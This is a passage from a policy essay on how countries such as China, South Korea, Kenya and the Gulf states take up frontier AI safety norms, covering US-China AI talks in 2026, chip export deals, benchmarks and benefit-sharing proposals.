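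Commerce explains some of this activity. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* notes that Z.ai and MiniMax discussed AI safety in their stock market listing documents, where investors expect a company to describe its risks. Foreign customers may ask about these risks too. Domestic fear also contributes, but the binding rules it has produced mostly concern other dangers. In April 2026, for example, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions, with strong protections for children (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

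### CnAISDA and the Chinese safety framework

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025, fits Acharya's account closely. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese experts who had worried about catastrophic risks for years and were well connected at home and abroad. They include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. They would be hard to dismiss as agents of a foreign campaign.

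The founders also grafted safety onto what the government already wanted. The association's Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", and one member, a research centre under the industry ministry, works mainly on industrial development. The founders linked existing universities and laboratories in a network instead of creating a new agency, so the government did not have to favour one institution over the others.

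They left out testing. Some member institutions test models, but as of June 2025 CnAISDA itself did not. Its main job was to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues think that the experts' concern is genuine but that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. Status therefore seems to have been the stronger motive for the people whose approval it needed. Like the ASEAN Regional Forum, CnAISDA gives rivals a place to talk and leaves inspection to others.

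Status matters less for the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is aimed largely at Chinese developers and regulators. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration released version 2.0 in September 2025. It covers the misuse of AI to obtain chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the loss of human control over advanced systems. The framework is not binding, though the Carnegie Endowment thinks it could preview technical standards and perhaps regulation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses yearly updates to keep its influence without rushing into new laws.

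Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. The same month, Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. Foreign pressure is unlikely to explain this, since no foreign government was offering China anything in return. Chinese officials may have been reading the same evidence as everyone else. Better models give every government more reason to worry, and a promoter could easily mistake the effect of that worry for the effect of its own diplomacy.

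### South Korea, Singapore, India and Kenya

South Korea has gone further in law than China. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and probably no Korean model had reached it when the law took effect. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

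Much of the act supports the AI industry, so commerce was an important motive. Public anger over sexual deepfakes in 2024 also made it easier to require labels on AI-generated content, and hosting the Seoul summit had given the government a reputation to maintain. Foreign pressure was mostly for lighter rules, which American industry groups requested.

South Korea's Naver and the United Arab Emirates' G42 are the only companies outside North America and Europe on METR's list of twelve published frameworks. G42 needs American chips and has Microsoft as an investor, so it had a commercial reason to look trustworthy to the US government even if nobody demanded a framework.

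Singapore has no leading frontier developer to regulate, but it has made itself a place where American and Chinese researchers can reach agreement. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes methods for evaluating whole systems, assessing loss of control and running tests securely. This research agenda does not bind companies, but it can influence what institutes elsewhere choose to test. The work serves both Singapore's status and its commercial interests, because a country that markets itself as a trusted business centre benefits from being trusted on AI.

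India announced its institute in January 2025 and, like China, built it from existing institutions. The institute has concentrated on problems that Indians already face, such as bias and deepfakes. When India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes, alongside jobs, science and wider access to computing. The summit attracted more governments than the Seoul summit had, and dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration. Companies promised to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. Both promises are worthwhile, but frontier developers committed to less than they had in Seoul, since neither promise requires them to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

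Kenya joined the international network of institutes before it had a testing body comparable to Britain's. Kenya's main legislative proposal, from 2023, would create a professional society and license work on AI and robotics. Okolo and Raji report criticism that the bill is narrow and lacks effective enforcement. Membership gave Kenya access to foreign expertise and a voice that few African governments have. These were good reasons to join, regardless of its views on frontier risks.

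The United States launched that network in November 2024 with ten founding members. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya were the only four from Asia or Africa, so neither India nor China was a founder. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as the American and British institutes had already done. A government that relies on others imitating it has to keep setting the example, and governments that copied the first institutes for status may now copy the new emphasis.

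### China as a promoter

China also promotes its own norms. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with US support. A few months earlier China had supported a US resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, so the two governments' programmes were not simply opposed.

A year later Beijing proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), the founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, and the organisation sits outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight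 more countries joined soon afterwards, while WAICO's leadership and governance remained unsettled.

China is also offering practical help. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a Tsinghua University centre, describes 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Chen reports that China's wider package combines training and infrastructure with a bid for more influence over global rules.

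Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see this as a way of spreading political control and helping Chinese companies. They argue that Chinese rules treat model safety primarily as a matter of protecting the regime. If other countries adopted similar rules, Chinese models would already comply, while American companies would face extra costs and awkward political choices. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, puts more weight on business and describes a decade-long contest over whose technology the developing world runs on and who sets the rules.

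On a more favourable reading, China is meeting needs that others neglect. Many of the countries that joined want trained staff, computing power and a say in decisions, which Western safety initiatives have seldom offered them. A country can gain from training even if China pays for it to win customers and votes.

We cannot tell from the membership list which reading is right. Brazil and Indonesia hold competitive elections and have their own laws on speech, and joining does not oblige them to copy Chinese censorship. They are also two of the five countries that the American chip rule of November 2026 singled out, so they have good reason to stay on good terms with both sides. Better evidence would be what the training courses teach and whether members later adopt Chinese content tests or procurement rules that favour Chinese models, but it is too early for either. Wong and Fedasiuk want the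 United States to help shape multilateral rules, which makes sense on both readings.

### When "safety" comes to mean something else

In Acharya's theory, local actors can prune a norm only if its core survives. For frontier AI safety, the core is that somebody tests the most capable models for severe dangers and somebody acts on a bad result. Local versions differ a great deal on both points.

| Local version | Does it cover severe frontier risks? | Must anyone act on a bad result? |
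|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, above a very high threshold | Yes, but the fines are small |
| China's governance framework | Yes, including weapons and loss of control | No, it is guidance |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | Yes, with published tests | No other developer has to |
| African Union's AI strategy | Hardly, it stresses other harms | No |
| Company promises in New Delhi | No, apart from any overlap with language tests | No |

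The African Union's strategy uses its own four categories of risk, which Okolo and Raji list as environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. This is a sensible agenda for countries without frontier developers, and it leaves room to add tests for weapons or cyberattack risks later. The developers' home countries would have to run most of those tests anyway.

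China is a harder case because its standards cover political risks as well as severe ones. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to how the state uses the term. A benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, includes a "content safety" category. Wong and Fedasiuk report that this covers "sensitive politics", such as territorial sovereignty and major national policies.

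The same benchmark also has questions about whether a model seeks power or is hostile to humanity. But the newsletter ChinAI found that the benchmark's early 2025 update gave results only for hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. All fifteen models hallucinated more than 10% of the time. That result is useful to customers, but it doesn't show whether any of the models could help with a cyberattack. The fact that a standard lists a topic is therefore weak evidence that it still covers that topic.

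Mixing political and severe risks in one benchmark does the most damage when a developer can make up for a bad score on one with a good score on the other. For example, a model might readily help users make nerve gas and score zero in that category. If the benchmark has ten equally weighted categories and the model gets full marks in the other nine, it still averages 90 out of 100. A promoter that cannot get political questions removed should at least ask for separate results on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with a minimum score in each. A regulator that cares about those dangers can agree without giving up any of its other tests.

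## Three kinds of country, and what each could be offered

The bargain over AI safety fails on a different premise in each kind of country. With China, which builds frontier models, leverage fails first. The United States has leverage over the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which want its chips for their data centres, but it has already promised them chips without asking for safety tests, so a threat to withhold them over testing would lack credibility. In Kenya, the premise that fails is practice. Kenya could easily sign a frontier commitment, but it mainly uses models built elsewhere, so hardly anyone there would have to do anything differently.

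### China can make threats of its own

Chinese developers want American chips, but the Chinese government wants to end their dependence on them. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than it could sell there before, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Chinese officials first told companies to buy it only when necessary, and later approved some orders. A government that expects Washington to cut off supplies again will value an American chip less than its performance suggests, which lowers R in the decision rule.

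The United States was not offering China H200 chips in exchange for safety measures. The licence terms required an independent laboratory to check the chips before they left for China, but did not require anyone to test the models that Chinese companies would train on them.

China can also hurt the promoter. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Within weeks the United States agreed to suspend for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended its new controls. Very few aid recipients could have made a donor drop a condition by threatening to withhold supplies that the donor's manufacturers needed.

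Before the two presidents met in September 2026, Chinese commentators cited in Asia Times predicted that more American curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. The prediction was partly bravado, since some of those firms were renting American chips abroad at the time. But a government that believes the prediction will not give up much in return for chips.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

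The US and China agreed to resume official talks on AI safety in the summer of 2026, after two years without any. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. AI then came up at the trade consultations before the summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, which proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

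President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the outcomes, including a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two measures and added that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. The two governments' accounts of their previous summit, in Beijing in May, had also differed. Liu compared those accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that the governments meant different things by stability.

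Neither the United States nor China has defined an AI incident. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it is also unclear what each would have to tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were far more precise in 1988. They agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. A missile launch is easier to define than an AI incident, but the United States and China could have started with examples, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights.

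The White House also limited what the dialogue could become. Its technology chief, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which says Xi called for more coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The article does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or military AI. Trump told reporters that the two had agreed "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe any. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained open.

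The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should "not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That is a weaker promise, because it leaves out minor actions and somebody has to decide which actions are major. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House put in writing that President Joe Biden and Xi wanted humans to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

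None of this obliges either country to test a frontier model. The 2026 talks gave the two governments a way to speak to each other, which helps only if both use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence chiefs.

### Why reciprocal commitments fit China better

In a reciprocal commitment, each country accepts a limit because the other does too, and neither pays the other. Suppose a country that tests its strongest models loses 30, mostly through delayed releases, and its testing gives each country a safety benefit of 20. Neither country will test alone, because it would lose 30 and gain only 20. If both test, each loses 30 and gains 40. The promoter doesn't need better chips than the target for this to work.

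The arrangement does need a way for each side to see what the other is doing. A country that secretly stopped testing would save 30 and lose only the 20 from its own tests, so it would gain 10 a year until the other found out and stopped too. After that, it would lose the 10 a year that cooperation had been worth. Cheating therefore leaves a country better off if it stays hidden for more than half the time the arrangement had left to run, and it is more tempting when both sides expect the arrangement to end soon. The trade truce is an unpromising model because the September summit extended it by only two months (García Herrero 2026, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*).

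Some precautions are worth taking even if other countries don't take them, and Chinese companies have begun to do so. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers published safety reports for only 3.6% of them. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside tests for frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Alibaba kept its most powerful new model closed. The Chinese government has also announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system. The better reporting is only a few weeks old and may not last, but the companies did not need an American offer to start it.

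Reciprocity would add most where a precaution involves a large sacrifice, above all delaying a strong model while a competitor releases its own. The two governments have also agreed least on these precautions. They could begin with smaller steps, such as publishing safety reports in a common format or comparing methods for testing whether a model can escape control.

Thorbecke wants these talks kept apart from the economic contest, with each side aiming only to learn what the other fears and what it is doing about it. The leverage problem supports this, because the United States would give up little by not using chips to bargain for Chinese testing. But the separation will be hard to arrange, because the September AI talks took place alongside trade talks, under the same Treasury secretary, and China regards export controls as part of the problem.

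In an agreement between equals, the promoter would also have to commit to more than it does when it imposes a condition. American federal law does not require developers to test their models, so the president could promise Xi only what the companies had volunteered to do or what the government does itself. The United States and the Soviet Union did not have this problem when they agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea in 1972, because each government commanded the ships it was making promises about.

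### What the Gulf states promised for their chips

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have cheap energy and plenty of money, but they cannot build large modern data centres without foreign chips. American officials used this dependence as leverage well before 2025. Under their pressure, the Emirati company G42 gave up Huawei, which was a real alternative supplier. G42 began removing Huawei equipment and selling its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

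The larger deals came with Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. American companies would run much of it. The preliminary deal covered 500,000 chips a year. Reuters reported that a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. In return, the Emirates agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, to guard against the chips being diverted, and to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

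Saudi Arabia launched a state-backed AI company, Humain, the same week, and Nvidia agreed to supply it with an initial 18,000 chips. That November, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington, the two countries signed a strategic partnership on AI.

American companies such as Microsoft received their licences first. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

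Most of these terms are about who gets the chips and who may use them.

| Term | Purpose | In the terms announced in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips from being resold or moved to barred buyers | Security | Yes |
| Limit which companies can use the computing power | Security | Yes, for the Abu Dhabi campus |
| Report to the US government on compliance | Security | Yes, for G42 and Humain |
| Invest in American data centres | Commercial | Yes, for the Emirates |
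| Test models for dangerous capabilities | Safety | No |
| Stop training or release at a risk threshold | Safety | No |

The closest thing to a safety term is an older, vaguer promise of "responsible" development and use of AI. It appears in the binding agreement that Microsoft and G42 developed with both governments to back their 2024 partnership. The companies did not publish the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it requires any particular test. The detailed conditions in the November 2025 licences are not public either. One of them might concern testing, but the Commerce Department would have had little reason to hide such a condition.

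G42 wrote its frontier safety framework to keep the voluntary commitment it made in Seoul. The United States did not make access to chips conditional on the framework.

### Why credibility fails first in the Gulf

The record on security suggests that conditions can work with these governments. G42 wanted American chips and investment, knew what was required, and complied. It removed equipment, which an inspector can easily confirm, before most of the reward arrived.

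A safety condition would start from a worse position. The hosts have already seen the United States approve chips for them without asking for tests, and they know it wants the sales and investment. If Washington threatened to withhold the next shipment because nobody had evaluated an Emirati model, they could reasonably expect it to give in. The World Bank had the same trouble with borrowers who had seen it pay after earlier broken promises.

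The promoter could still fix this by attaching conditions to the chips it has not yet delivered. The 35,000 chips for G42 were about 7% of one year's supply under the preliminary deal, if the two figures count similar chips, so much of the reward was still undelivered at the end of 2025. The licence for each later batch could require the buyer to report training runs above a set size and show who had tested the resulting model. Complying would take little extra work, because most customers at the Abu Dhabi campus would be American companies that test their largest models anyway.

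Such a rule would most affect companies that train their own models, such as G42, Humain and the Technology Innovation Institute. G42 has the least to lose because it has already written a framework, and it could be a useful ally for the promoter. Saudi Arabia has nothing comparable yet, so the promoter might offer Humain help with testing before demanding results.

The condition would have to come before the chips do, because chips are so hard to withdraw once installed.

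### Kenya and the models it does not build

In 15 Nairobi clinics run by the private company Penda Health, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o checks clinicians' decisions as they work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits there. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The difference in how many patients felt better afterwards was not statistically significant, and OpenAI took part in the study. Even so, Kenyans have good reason to want this use of AI.

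The Seoul commitments would do almost nothing for those clinics directly. Kenya has no company that trains models near the usual thresholds, so no company there could promise to withhold one. It also has no frontier weights to protect from theft, and it isn't the "home government" of any signatory. Kenya could adopt the whole text as law and pass any inspection without making the model in the clinic any safer.

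Making aid depend on such a law would therefore produce a law that exists only on paper. It could also cause resentment. Kenya sold the World Bank the same agricultural reform four times, and its voters have since become much more hostile to foreign conditions. In June 2024 President William Ruto withdrew a finance bill that would have raised many taxes after protesters broke into parliament. Security forces killed dozens of people during the protests, and many demonstrators blamed the IMF, whose programme called for higher revenue. Few Kenyans would protest against testing AI models, but a testing law that came as part of an IMF package could provoke the same anger.

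Other requests would suit Kenya better, starting with shared evaluation results. Kenya is already in the international network of government institutes and has taken part in joint tests that included Swahili. If the institutes gave Kenya the non-public results for a model before a ministry signed a contract, officials could avoid a model that gave bad medical advice in Swahili or was easy to misuse. In return, Kenya could supply tests in languages that developers seldom check, such as Kikuyu and Luo. Both sides would benefit at once, so neither would have to trust the other for long.

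A procurement rule would give those results some force. Many governments already buy medicines this way. Since 2001 the World Health Organization has assessed drugs for diseases such as HIV and malaria, and countries without a large regulator can rely on its list when they buy. A Kenyan ministry could likewise buy only models that a recognised institute had tested, without employing a large team of evaluators itself.

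The rule would not cover Penda's clinics, which are private, unless health regulators adopted it too. Officials might also ignore it. In 2020 Kenya's auditor general found that the state medical supplies agency had broken procurement rules in buying 7.8 billion shillings' worth of Covid-19 equipment. Kenya is also a small customer, so a developer might not change a model to keep its business. African governments bought Covid-19 vaccines together in 2021, and buying AI services together would give them more bargaining power.

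Kenya could introduce incident reporting by extending its 2018 cybercrime act, which requires operators of computer systems to report attacks to a national committee within 24 hours. Parliament could require them to report serious AI failures too, such as a clinical assistant repeatedly recommending a dangerous dose. The committee could not fix the model, so the report would also have to reach the developer, and the purchase contract could require the developer to reply. I expect this would work less well at first than a procurement rule, because a hospital has to admit a mistake to report it.

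Kenyans have their own reasons to support some of this. Mobile money handles a large share of the country's payments, which makes AI-assisted fraud a local worry. Kenyan workers have also labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI through a contractor, some for less than $2 an hour, and they might want a safety agreement to cover their working conditions, which the Seoul text does not mention.

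### Proposals to trade benefits for safety

Several researchers have suggested a broader exchange, in which countries that lead in AI share its benefits with countries that accept safety rules. The best-known proposal is Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), in which member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems with other states, and act together to stop non-members from undercutting them, for example by controlling chip exports. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Lewis Ho and colleagues (2023) considered an international partnership that would build or buy advanced systems and distribute them to countries that would otherwise lack them, though they recognised that this could also spread the systems' dangers.

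*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing resources such as computing power, sharing access to finished models, and sharing the money that AI earns. These benefits create different incentives. A country can spend money on anything. A donor can stop providing computing power but can't take back what the country has already used, while a developer can end access to a model within hours.

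Monitored access is the easiest of these to imagine. A developer would give a country a strong model for an agreed purpose, such as finding flaws in government software, and watch for misuse. This would directly reduce one risk, since the developer could stop an attacker. But it would also let a foreign company see which weaknesses a government was looking for. And after the order of June 2026, governments will doubt that access will last. A promise of notice and a transition period could make the offer more attractive, but it would have to come from the US government.

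Shared computing is more like ordinary aid, and the aid record suggests a way to run it. Suppose a promoter sets aside 1,000 chips in its own data centres for researchers in five countries. It guarantees each country 100 chips and divides the other 500 every year according to how well each national institute finds hidden flaws in test models. As in Svensson's shared fund, an official who cuts one country's share can give the chips to another. The guaranteed share ensures that weak institutes, which need help, still get some.

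Neither exchange would do much about the most dangerous models. Kenya can offer useful testing in Swahili in return for 200 chips, but it has no frontier developer to restrain, and the countries that do have one can pay for their own computing. Benefit sharing is still worth doing for countries like Kenya, and may make them less inclined to see safety rules as a way to hold them back. But a promoter should not expect it to restrain developers in Beijing or San Francisco.

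US policy has so far moved towards sales. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to export packages of American chips, models and applications. The order calls for measures to keep the systems secure, but buyers do not have to adopt an evaluation regime to get access. Other countries will compare any offer that includes safety conditions with this programme.

### Where the comparison with aid breaks down

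An aid programme may try to change policy in a hundred countries, whereas a few companies build nearly all frontier models. This makes adoption easier in one way, because a promoter could cover most of the danger by reaching perhaps a dozen firms, some of them through market access and without their governments' agreement. But conditional aid is harder to use, because most of those firms are in China and the United States, which no donor can pressure much. Averages from aid research are also less useful for AI. A policy that worked in 80 of 100 countries would be a great success for a donor, but it would fail for AI if China and the United States were among the other 20.

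Kenya's repeated failure to reform its agriculture hurt mainly Kenyans, and the World Bank could have withdrawn. A country promoting AI safety standards can't escape the risk by withdrawing, because an untested model abroad may help someone attack its power grid. On balance this makes conditions harder to use, because the target country knows that its refusal may hurt the promoter too. It also makes reciprocal commitments easier, because each side gains from the other's precautions.

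The speed of change in AI mostly makes adoption harder. Poland applied to join the EU in 1994 and became a member ten years later, under broadly the same offer. In the two and a half years since the Seoul summit, leading companies have weakened their promise to pause, and American policy on chips and models has changed repeatedly. A country that spent three years building an institute around today's tests might finish with the wrong tests and a reward that had lost much of its value. Fast change also helps the promoter, however, because buyers keep needing newer chips and the promoter can attach a condition to each generation, while a donor that has paid for a road has little left to withhold.

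The EU also knew what it was asking for. Candidates had to adopt some 80,000 pages of existing law, which was tedious but clear. Promoters of AI safety have not settled on the tests, and the United States has not settled its own law. This makes adoption harder, because a country may comply with one version and then face another. But it also gives countries a chance to shape the standards, which EU candidates never had. Sierra Leone signed the Paris declaration before anyone had written the common framework for evaluating models, so it can still argue for tests in Krio, the language most of its people share.
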